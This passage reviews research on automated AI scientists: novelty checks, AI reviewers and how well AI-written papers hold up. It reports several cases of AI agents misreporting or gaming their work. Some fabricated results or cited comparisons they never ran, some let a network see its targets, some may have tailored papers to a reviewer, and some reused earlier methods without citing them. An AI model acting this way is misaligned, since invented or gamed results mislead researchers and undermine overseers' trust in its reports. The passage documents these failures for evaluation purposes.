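Liu and colleagues then ran seven checks on the same proposals. Each check received a title, a short description and a fixed pool of earlier papers to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every check except AutoResearchClaw's, which uses no model. Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in January 2026, so the team built its two main test sets around papers that appeared after March 2026.

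The first set consists of disguised papers. The team took 100 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had highlighted in 2026, and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each one as a proposal for new work, at four levels of disguise. The lightest only changes "we did" to "we propose". The heaviest keeps the core method but starts from a different problem, leaves out the method's name and specific numbers, and changes the order and emphasis. The team checked each proposal against a pool containing the original paper and up to 19 related older ones, so a good check should reject it. Five papers were dropped because they lacked a usable pool, which left 380 disguises. The team then removed the original from each pool and ran the check again. This time the proposal should pass, because nothing left in the pool does the same thing.

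The second set consists of ideas that researchers later carried out, at least in part. Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3,000 ideas based on 30 recent papers. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the contributions of each idea and looked for them in papers from before and after March 2026. The team kept 400 ideas that had at least one contribution established in later papers and none found in earlier ones. A check that rejects one of these ideas would have stopped work that researchers went on to do.

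The table shows the results for these two sets. ScholarEval is a separate tool that scores an idea against earlier papers, and ClaimNov is the team's own check.

| Check | Disguises rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024 version) | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| The AI Scientist (template-free) | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
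| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's first check rejected every disguise, but also about half of the later-realised ideas. It often rejected a disguise without finding the right paper. Even when Liu and colleagues let it name up to three papers, the original was among them in only 292 of the 380 cases. The high rejection rate may come from the instruction to be "a harsh critic", the rule that an undecided idea fails, or both, since the audit did not test them separately.

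Some of the extreme figures depend on choices made by Liu and colleagues. ResearchAgent has no pass mark, so they let an idea through only if it scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They also chose the cut-off for ScholarEval. With the best cut-off for this data, ScholarEval would have caught 359 disguises and rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas. AutoResearchClaw's result is easier to interpret. The system checks word overlap and caught only disguises of the lightest kind, so a thorough paraphrase is enough to get past it.

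The same checks were much less strict in use than in the audit. In the 2024 diffusion run, 49 of The AI Scientist's 51 ideas passed. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran Si and colleagues' filter on new proposals, and it removed only about 1% of them. The audit used a newer judge, but the choice of papers for comparison probably matters more. The audit compared each later-realised idea with a pool of closely related papers, typically about 170, whereas a keyword search of the whole literature may miss the closest ones. The 52% and 96% therefore describe how the checks behave when the search works well, not how many good ideas they have discarded in practice.

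### Checking one claim at a time

ClaimNov is based on the observation that most good papers contain some old parts. It splits a proposal into its main claims, usually two or three, and labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. For each claim, it finds the most similar claims of the same type in the earlier papers. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). The program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest as *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on, and combines them:

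coverage = (*e*₁ + α*e*₂ + α²*e*₃ + …) / (1 + α + α² + …)

The discount α is 0.5, so each match counts half as much as the one before it. A claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. Suppose a claim has three matches with ratings of 5, 3 and 2, which convert to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The numerator is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125 and the denominator is 1.75. The coverage is 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75, so the novelty is 0.25.

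The proposal's overall score is a weighted average of its claims' scores. Problem claims have a weight of 0.4, results 0.3, methods 0.2 and resources 0.1. If the claim above is a method claim and the proposal also has a problem claim with a novelty of 0.75, the proposal scores (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 0.6 = 0.58.

This score can make a proposal look newer than it is. If one earlier paper covers a claim completely and the other nine matches are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.5, because the unrelated matches dilute the perfect one. Sonnet 4.6 therefore decides the outcome. It reads the claims, their matches and ratings, and the abstracts of up to eight papers, and judges whether any one paper already does substantially what the proposal describes. In one of the team's examples, a heavily disguised paper on reinforcement learning scored 0.52, but Sonnet 4.6 rejected it because a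 single earlier paper covered three of its four claims with a rating of 4. The proposal passed once the team removed that paper from the pool.

ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguises and raised false alarms on 1.5% of the later-realised ideas. When Liu and colleagues gave the same judge the eight closest abstracts without the list of claims, false alarms rose to 11.8%. They also tried rejecting any proposal whose central claim had been established by an earlier paper. This rule caught every disguise but rejected 57% of the later-realised ideas.

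Two further test sets test the checks on work that is only partly new. One contains 160 proposals based on papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. A reviewer of each paper had objected that an earlier paper already made one of its claims. The AI Scientist's first check rejected 53% of the proposals from papers that ICLR had accepted and 40% of those from papers it had turned down, so its verdicts did not predict the conference's decisions. ClaimNov rejected 3% of both groups. The reviewers' objections are imperfect labels, since annotators who checked 100 of them found that only 59 were genuine disputes about novelty.

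The team made the other set by adding one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 ideas that were later realised. ClaimNov kept 91 of these mixed proposals, CoI-Agent kept 76, The AI Scientist's first check kept 18, and Si and colleagues' filter kept none.

CoI-Agent did almost as well as ClaimNov on the two main sets without splitting proposals into claims. The small difference could be due to chance, because many ideas in the test build on the same few papers. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms came from ideas based on a single paper. A check may need little more than CoI-Agent's rule of rejecting only near copies, at least for proposals that are either wholly old or wholly new.

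### Is 97% realistic?

The disguises are rewritten versions of single papers, and ClaimNov does much worse on ideas that overlap with earlier work naturally. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 judged that 837 of the 3,000 generated ideas had already been done in a paper in the pool. Liu and colleagues report ClaimNov's verdicts on 407 of these ideas, and it rejected only 18% of them. Some of Opus's matches were wrong, but annotators who read 15 of the matched ideas agreed that nine had already been done. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine. The judge with only the abstracts rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new.

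The annotators also read 45 of the later-realised ideas and found that 17 already existed in the pool. ClaimNov rejected none of the 17, and CoI-Agent rejected two. The low false-alarm rates therefore partly reflect how rarely these systems reject generated ideas, whether or not the ideas are new.

Larger pools also make the task harder. ClaimNov caught 35 of 40 heavily disguised papers when the pool held 20 papers, but only 28 when it held about 200. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it also rejected eight of the 40 after the original was removed from the pool, compared with one for ClaimNov.

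Sonnet 4.6 judged disguises and ideas that it had written itself, which could have made the task easier or harder than judging another model's writing. Liu and colleagues partly tested this by using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as ClaimNov's final judge. With gpt-oss-120b, ClaimNov rejected only one of the 400 later-realised ideas but caught 83% of the disguises. The low false-alarm rate doesn't depend on Sonnet 4.6, but the high catch rate may. All of the proposals were about AI research, so the results may not carry over to other fields.

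### Finding the earlier paper

A fixed pool leaves out the hardest step, which is finding the one relevant paper among millions. Gupta and Pruthi tested this step by having GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and checking whether models could detect the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
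| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when given the original, so most of the failures came from the search. GPT-4o may have done better in the last row only because it had written the disguises. Gupta and Pruthi also tested 36 of the proposals on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, and neither found any source. Newer models probably search better than these two 2024 models, but a check will still pass a copy as new if it doesn't retrieve the original.

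Gupta and Pruthi's main study looked for copying that nobody had requested. Thirteen experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' code, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from The AI Scientist. The experts rated each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with one or two existing methods). When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier paper's authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The figure is 36% if it includes cases in which they did not respond.

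One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposes measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". Gupta and Pruthi matched its method part by part to a 2023 paper that calls the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix. The experts gave a 5 to DualDiff, one of The AI Scientist's papers, which combines two denoising networks with learned weights, like the two-branch paper described earlier. Its closest match was a 2024 paper on mixtures of experts, which The AI Scientist did not cite despite its long search for references. In an outside test described in the next section, the system's novelty check also accepted micro-batching, a long-established training technique, as new.

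These findings weaken the earlier result that experts rated the agent's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. Two of the four published examples turned out to be old or largely old, and ordinary reviewers had missed this. But Gupta and Pruthi's instructions encouraged their experts to find copying. They told the experts to be suspicious, explained that the study expected to find plagiarism, and asked them to concentrate on strong cases. In four cases, the researchers whose earlier work had allegedly been copied thought the overlap was much smaller than the expert had claimed. More importantly, the experts did not examine human proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent existing methods under new names, so without that comparison the 24% can't show that models do it more often.

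### Do AI judges agree with experts about novelty?

Even with the right papers, an AI judge may assess novelty differently from an expert. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this on research questions without methods or results. They reconstructed the questions behind 746 well-cited computer science papers, gave six models the earlier work each paper built on, and had each model write five questions.

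For 50 of the papers, two experts and two AI judges decided whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five questions was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from the paper.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
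| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts and the AI judges disagreed about which side was better overall. Both sides had advantages. GPT-5.5 had five attempts for each paper, but the paper's question came from a study that had already succeeded, and a model given the paper's contributions had reconstructed the question.

The experts complained that the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore had the AI judges rate how closely each question was tied to its sources, and this time the judges favoured the paper's question in 82% and 90% of cases. The researchers report that these ratings strongly match the experts' views on obviousness, agreeing with the first expert 72% to 76% of the time and with the second 46% to 50%. However, always choosing the paper's question would have agreed with them more often, 78% and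 56% of the time. The ratings explain the experts' general preference for the papers' questions but don't help predict which individual questions an expert will like.

A prompt change supports the same explanation. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictions from the prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro, its questions became broader and the AI judge's originality scores for them fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. An automated scientist that selects ideas by such scores would tend to choose the narrower questions.

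Other evidence suggests that AI judges are too generous. *Is this Idea Novel? (2026)* gave several models an idea, related papers and a scoring guide, and found that they rarely called an idea "not novel", even when that was the correct answer. This seems to contradict the audit, in which several checks rejected almost everything. The results probably differ because the verdict depends heavily on how a prompt frames the task.

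Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. They collected papers submitted to ICLR 2026 whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or clearly disputed, and added ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from only the name of a research area. Six models judged single ideas or picked the more novel of two. When a model was comparing two ideas, telling it that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points.

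When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against crediting trivial contributions, GPT-5.4's score on single human ideas rose from 66.6 to 76.6 out of 100, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.5 to 73.9. Giving the judges abstracts of related papers raised scores by at most about six points. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary model with a simple prompt.

Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every idea from Sonnet 4.5 was less novel than the human idea it was paired with, which may not always be true. To test this, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea, including 25 pairs that Opus 4.6 had got wrong. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30. One expert's judgment is weak support for the labels, but the finding of instability doesn't depend on them, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair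 can't both be right.

### Ideas that researchers later took up

Researchers can judge ideas by comparing them with later papers, without relying on anyone's opinion of their novelty. For *HindSight* (2026), Jiang had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them using a literature search of papers from before June 2023. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored zero if no paper was similar enough. Otherwise it received the score of its best match, weighted 60% on citations and 40% on publication at a top conference.

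With the literature search, 81% of the ideas matched a later paper, compared with 42% without it. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, gave both groups almost the same score for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) but rated the ideas written without a search as more novel. Among the ideas written with a search, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower against later papers, with a correlation of −0.29. For ideas written without a search, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

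Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Some examples fit this, such as a broad game-theory framework for AI alignment that received 8 out of 10 but matched no later research. But ideas score higher when they resemble what many researchers went on to do, and unusual ideas are less likely to resemble it. Even a good judge of novelty would therefore be expected to show roughly this negative correlation between its ratings and the scores. Jiang acknowledges that the method may undervalue truly original ideas.

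The test also has a flaw in its dates. Llama's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the June 2023 limit, so the model may have learned about "future" papers from those months during training. Jiang mistakenly describes the six months as a safety margin. The problem affects both sets of ideas, so it is unlikely to explain the gap between them, but it makes the match rates less reliable.

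*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known individual case, in which a 2024 paper by The AI Scientist proposed explaining grokking, the delayed learning effect mentioned earlier, by tracking how compressible the network is. Months later, DeMoss and colleagues published a deeper and better-executed study of effectively the same idea. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, suggested that the system and the researchers had arrived at the idea separately from the same existing knowledge.

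The system's builders had chosen grokking as a topic, and the system wrote hundreds of papers, so one match is not surprising. Liu and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how common such matches are. Of the 3,000 ideas that Sonnet 4.6 wrote, 407, or about 14%, contained something that later papers established and earlier ones had not. The annotators' corrections would reduce that to about 8%. The share of whole ideas that someone later carried out could be lower, because most of the matches involve only part of an idea, or higher, because the search covered only later papers that cited the same starting paper.

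## Do the finished papers pass review, and what does a pass show?

Machine-learning conferences judge papers by peer review, in which a few researchers read each submission, score it and recommend whether to accept it. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme. Workshops review papers too, but accept a larger share of them.

### The workshop experiment

Yamada and colleagues tested The AI Scientist this way at ICLR 2025, with the agreement of the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers. They submitted three papers written by its template-free version to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that AI systems had written some of them, but not which ones.

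One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold and 7 means a good paper. It ranked in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned before the experiment, because it didn't want to set a precedent while researchers had no agreed rules for publishing fully automated work.

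The paper that passed review is the one mentioned earlier on combining familiar parts in new ways, and its method failed. The system had penalised large changes in a small network's representation from one step of the input to the next. On the arithmetic expressions, the penalty brought no real improvement and sometimes did harm. A negative result suited this workshop well, and the reviewers praised the analysis of it. The workshop was also fairly easy to get into, accepting about 70% of submissions compared with 32% at the main conference. The team reviewed its own three papers and judged that none was good enough for the main conference and that only the one that passed, a borderline case, met the standard of a workshop.

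The system can produce a paper that a workshop would accept, but three submissions are too few to show how often it does. One pass in three is statistically compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The result also doesn't show that the papers were worse than average, because three papers that each had the workshop's usual 70% chance of passing would still get one pass or none about 22% of the time.

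People had selected the three papers, so they were not typical output either. For the one that passed, they chose one of 25 ideas, one of eight attempts at the experiments and one of 24 drafts. They threw out drafts with broken citations, missing figures or the wrong length. Reviewers mark papers down for such faults, so a draft picked at random would probably have scored lower.

### What the workshop's reviewers missed

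After the review, Yamada and colleagues reported a problem in the code behind the successful paper. The program generated the training and test expressions at random without checking for duplicates, so about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. The paper is about how networks handle expressions they haven't seen, but the network could have answered more than half of the test from memory. The overlap also weakens the negative result, because a network that has memorized an expression gets it right with or without the penalty, which could have hidden a real benefit.

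The reviewers mainly asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should help, tests on other kinds of network, and more tasks. These are sensible criticisms that a reader can make from the manuscript alone.

The manuscript also misled at least one reviewer. The reviewer who gave the 7 liked the idea of "squeezing" the network's hidden state (its internal memory), but according to the team's own analysis, the penalty acted on the representation of the input instead, and the paper's description was unclear on this point. The paper also credited a 2016 textbook with inventing the type of network it used, which dates from 1997.

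### The Automated Reviewer

Three human reviews can't cover hundreds of papers, so Yamada and colleagues also use the Automated Reviewer, The AI Scientist's own AI judge. It runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and works from the manuscript's text and the NeurIPS conference's reviewing guidelines. The model writes five independent reviews of each paper. It then takes the role of decision-maker, reads the reviews, and accepts or rejects the paper.

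The team tested the reviewing model by comparing its decisions with ICLR's real ones. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose outcomes the model might have seen in training, and a separate set from 2025, whose outcomes it could not have seen. The figures for human reviewers come from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees.

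| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer agreed with 83% of the acceptances and 48% of the rejections, while the second human committee agreed with 48% of the acceptances and 83% of the rejections. Their averages are the same, but the Automated Reviewer mostly erred by accepting about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and the second committee by rejecting about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

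Sakana AI concludes that the Automated Reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers at scoring new papers. That is true on average, but the Automated Reviewer accepts more bad papers, which matters when most of the papers are weak. Suppose 10 papers in a batch of 100 deserve acceptance. At the error rates above, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 55 papers, 8 of them rightly, and a human committee would accept about 20, 5 of them rightly. A pass from either would be weak evidence that a paper deserves acceptance, but the Automated Reviewer would let through about three times as many bad papers.

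The reviewer's leniency depends on the prompt. When the team added an instruction to reject in cases of doubt, the share of rejected papers that it accepted fell from 45% to 18%, and the share of accepted papers that it rejected rose from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the team kept the original prompt. The choice of model had a larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected papers, and GPT-4o accepted only 3%.

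The human comparison has two weaknesses. The committees and the Automated Reviewer judged different papers from different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues acknowledge. Also, the accepted ICLR papers were final versions that their authors had improved after review, while the rejected ones were first submissions, which probably made the two groups easier to tell apart.

The Automated Reviewer was not lenient towards The AI Scientist's own papers. It rejected all three workshop submissions with its usual prompt. With a prompt adjusted to a workshop's standard, it accepted only the one that the human reviewers liked.

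### Do newer models write better papers?

Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to score papers that The AI Scientist wrote with models from 2023 to 2025. Papers written with newer models tended to score higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law" and expects future versions of the system to be substantially more capable.

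The high rate of wrong acceptances doesn't refute this by itself, because a reviewer that scored every paper too high by the same amount would still rank better papers above worse ones. But this reviewer is not very good at ranking. On the 2025 papers, it had about a 65% chance of placing an accepted paper above a rejected one, compared with 50% for guessing. A more serious possibility is that it is more lenient toward better-written papers. Newer models write more smoothly, and the Automated Reviewer reads only the text, so its scores could rise even if the experiments behind the papers stayed the same.

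The samples are small as well. Each point on Yamada and colleagues' chart comes from three ideas, which gave six papers for the template-free version and three for the template-based one. A second chart shows that scores improve when the system may run more experiments. Each point there covers six papers with five reviews each. The error bars treat the 30 reviews as independent samples, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent, so the bars are too short.

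Newer models write better code, so some real improvement is likely, but the chart can't show how much of it reached the science. Experts would have to compare papers from old and new models without knowing which were which. The scores are also low in absolute terms. The best of the template-based runs, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on grokking, averaged 3.4 out of 10, and papers from the newest models in the chart only approach the borderline for workshop acceptance.

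### An outside test

The results so far come from the system's builders. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based version themselves, with GPT-4o. They set the goal of reducing the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two seed ideas and wrote a small template that trains a simple recommender on 100,000 film ratings.

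The system added ten ideas to the two seed ideas and marked all twelve as novel. One was micro-batching, an old technique that splits the training data into very small groups. Another was a seed idea, "e-fold cross-validation", on which researchers had already published papers under that name. The system cited none of them in its paper on the idea, although its search engine lists them.

Five of the twelve experiments, including the one on micro-batching, failed because of coding errors. Some of those that ran didn't test what they were meant to. The e-fold experiment was supposed to compare four settings, but the code used the first one throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. In another case, the system presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although it also used more memory.

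The seven finished papers had a median of five references. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". The system's built-in reviewer correctly recommended rejecting all seven. Its reasons included the use of a single small dataset, which came from Beel and colleagues' template. However, it overlooked the flawed experiments and the missing sections.

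Beel and colleagues also gave this reviewer ten human papers, five accepted by a conference and five rejected. It recommended rejecting nine and accepted only one, which the conference had rejected. (They write that the nine included four accepted papers, but the figures add up only if they included all five.) So the early reviewer was far too strict, while the later one is too lenient. The early reviewer's strictness fits the team's own comparison of models, in which GPT-4o rejected 88% of the accepted papers.

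The test covers one small template, one dataset and a model from May 2024, and an undergraduate set it up, so its failure rates are not a guide to current systems. It found faults that a casual reader would miss, and Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline. They estimate that each paper cost $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work, so even a system with these faults can produce papers much faster than people can check them.

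### Papers that AI reviewers rate above human ones

ScientistTwo, a September 2026 system that tries to improve on published methods, has the most impressive scores so far. Nam and colleagues gave it 107 problems from papers at three leading conferences. It beat the published result on 86 of them and wrote a paper about each, averaging $3,765 and two and a half days per problem.

Two AI reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored the papers. ScientistTwo also uses ScholarPeer's criticism to improve its drafts, so ScholarPeer's scores partly measure how well ScientistTwo responds to that criticism. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer played no part in development, so it is the fairer test. The table compares each group of human papers with ScientistTwo's papers on the same problems.

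| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer score | Stanford score | Stanford acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, human | 5 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 60% |
| ICLR 2026, ScientistTwo | 4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 75% |
| NeurIPS 2025, human | 38 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 76% |
| NeurIPS 2025, ScientistTwo | 33 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 76% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, human | 64 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 97% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, ScientistTwo | 49 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69% |

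Nam and colleagues emphasise that ScientistTwo's papers score above the average accepted paper at ICLR and NeurIPS. The lead is 0.1 or 0.2 points in the Stanford reviewer's scores. They also say that human papers chosen as spotlights, which a conference singles out as especially good, score higher than ScientistTwo's. Across all the problems, the Stanford reviewer accepted 94 of the 107 human papers (88%) and 62 of ScientistTwo's 86 (72%). Counting the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo found no improvement would lower its acceptance rate to 58%.

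On the ICML problems, one round of extra experiments and revision in response to ScholarPeer's criticism raised the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate from 49% to 73.5%. A second round raised ScholarPeer's own rate from 80% to 94%, but the Stanford reviewer's fell to 69%. The second round may have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer rather than improved them, although the Stanford reviewer's drop amounts to only two papers.

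The Stanford reviewer is poor at telling stronger papers from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues, who built ResearchArena, had it score 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, but the Stanford reviewer separated them by only 0.25, so a lead of 0.1 points in its scores means very little. They read its reviews as accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. The Automated Reviewer is lenient in the same way, and so, to a lesser degree, are the AI judges that mark invented tasks.

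Nine experienced human reviewers also compared ScientistTwo's 33 papers on NeurIPS problems with accepted human papers, on a scale where 3 means equal and higher numbers favour ScientistTwo. Its papers averaged 3.0 overall, doing better than the human papers on the range of experiments (3.5) and slightly worse on the soundness of the method (2.9). This is stronger evidence than the AI scores, and much stronger than one pass at a workshop. But the developers ran the comparison, it leaves out the five NeurIPS problems on which the system failed, and ScientistTwo started each time from a question that a leading conference had already found worthwhile.

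Nam and colleagues also scored four papers accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors. The Stanford reviewer gave them 3.8 on average and would have accepted none, though four papers are too few to judge a whole conference. It gave 2.5 to three papers by the template-free AI Scientist, presumably the workshop submissions, one of which had received 6.33 from human reviewers. The human reviewers applied a workshop's standard, while the Stanford reviewer applied a main conference's. A pass therefore means little unless the venue is named.

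### Reading the code and logs

An automated scientist leaves behind its code, results files and logs, but the Automated Reviewer doesn't check the paper against them. Yamada and colleagues wanted it to work under the same conditions as human reviewers, who usually judge the manuscript. When they inspected the code themselves, they found faults that no manuscript would show. Besides the overlapping test set, they found that the language-model template often led the system to "cheat" by letting the network see the text it was supposed to predict, which looks like an excellent result in the finished paper.

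Zhang and colleagues measured how access to a paper's files changes its review. The Stanford reviewer first scored ResearchArena's 117 papers from the manuscripts. Then the three agents that had written the papers reviewed all of them with read-only access to the code and results. Finally, pairs of the study's authors checked each paper against its files.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript | Score with code and results | Papers that contradict their files | Papers with false references |
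|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

When papers were judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's matched the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42, and scored half a point higher than Codex's. When the files were considered too, the lead over Codex almost disappeared. Claude Code occasionally invented results when an experiment broke down, and Kimi Code reported comparisons it had never run. Codex rarely invented anything, but 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference.

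The two rounds had different reviewers with different instructions, so the fall in scores can't be attributed to the files alone. Human papers sometimes contradict their code too, but nobody scored any in the second round, so there is no human baseline for the size of the fall. The counts of contradictions are more reliable, because a number in a paper can be checked directly against the results file.

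*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditors answered the same question with or without the records of the work. Luo and colleagues built a balanced set of sound and faulty research, with some faults that had arisen naturally and others they had planted. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who had the records were right 81.5% of the time. The paper also reports that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of entirely fabricated papers in the worst condition another team tested.

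Access to code also helps in reviewing human-written papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for finding discrepancies between a paper and its code. One wrote that no reviewer could have found such a problem, if real, from the manuscript. Another thought the AI reviewers did better than the human ones only in checking code. Similarly, the in-house reviewer in Fujimura's system, which had the records, caught a claim that the study's own control experiment contradicted.

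Some developers now publish the records along with the papers. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine learning papers from nine suggested topics. The team kept the weak results and failures, along with the plans, code and logs, so readers don't have to trust a selection as they do with the workshop experiment. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They judged some papers worth reviewing and a few strong, but they also found narrow experiments, weak methods and breaches of research integrity. Two of the system's builders are among the named reviewers, a small flaw in an otherwise unusually open evaluation.

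Logs can also mislead if the agent that does the work writes the record. Tang and colleagues point out that such an agent may add experiments, change the criteria for success or declare success too early, and that this is hard to detect afterwards. In FARS, a separate program therefore hands out experiments one at a time, records progress and checks that each output is complete. Beel and colleagues recommend that published logs include original prompts, every code change and abandoned runs.

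ScientistTwo also uses its records to repair the paper before anyone reads it. Without the repairs, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from their code, and 19 of 1,840 references were false. After agents corrected these faults, the 49 remaining papers passed all the checks. The checks confirm that the code produces the reported numbers and that the paper describes the code, but not that the experiment was a good test. Rerunning the workshop paper's code would probably reproduce its results too, even though more than half of the test set was in the training data.

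## Have the findings been confirmed outside the system?

Rerunning a system's code can't reveal a badly designed experiment, so a finding needs a check that the system did not produce. One such check is a laboratory test, such as whether yeast grows, because the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper is. Another is to test the claim against held-out data, which the system did not have when it made the claim. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check whether each step of a proof follows the rules of logic.

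Ding and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the strongest available check, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments, with human judgement and a model's opinion near the bottom. As an example of the weakest kind, they cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work.

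Physical experiments can mislead too. A 2023 paper reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how the compounds had been identified. An experiment also confirms only what it measures, so a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may still not help patients.

Four systems have the best-documented outside checks in the natural sciences:

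| System | What people chose | What the system chose | How people tested the findings | Who did the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers yeast system | Yeast, the databases and the form of the question | Which nutrient might change resistance to which stress | Growth of yeast cultures | The team's automated laboratory |
| Robin | The disease | The cell process to target, the drugs and the follow-up experiments | Cells in culture | Its developers |
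| Co-Scientist | The research goal and which proposals to test | The drugs or targets to propose | Cancer cells and miniature lab-grown livers | Its developers and collaborating scientists |
| Kosmos | The objective and the dataset | The analyses and the conclusions | Repeat analyses and other datasets | Collaborating scientists |

### Nine hypotheses about yeast

The yeast system comes from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where Ross King's group works on the robot scientists Adam and Eve. In a September press release, Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes the system as Eve updated with language models and automated reasoning. The study itself, by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, shows that most of the question-finding doesn't involve a language model:

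1. A program searches about 60,000 facts from public databases for patterns, such as a group of yeast strains that all tolerate lithium badly.
2. A regression links these patterns to the amino acid levels measured in 4,678 strains, each of which lacks one gene. This step produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that strains with poor lithium tolerance contain less arginine.
3. For each amino acid, the system picks the hypothesis with the highest weight and a second amino acid as a control.
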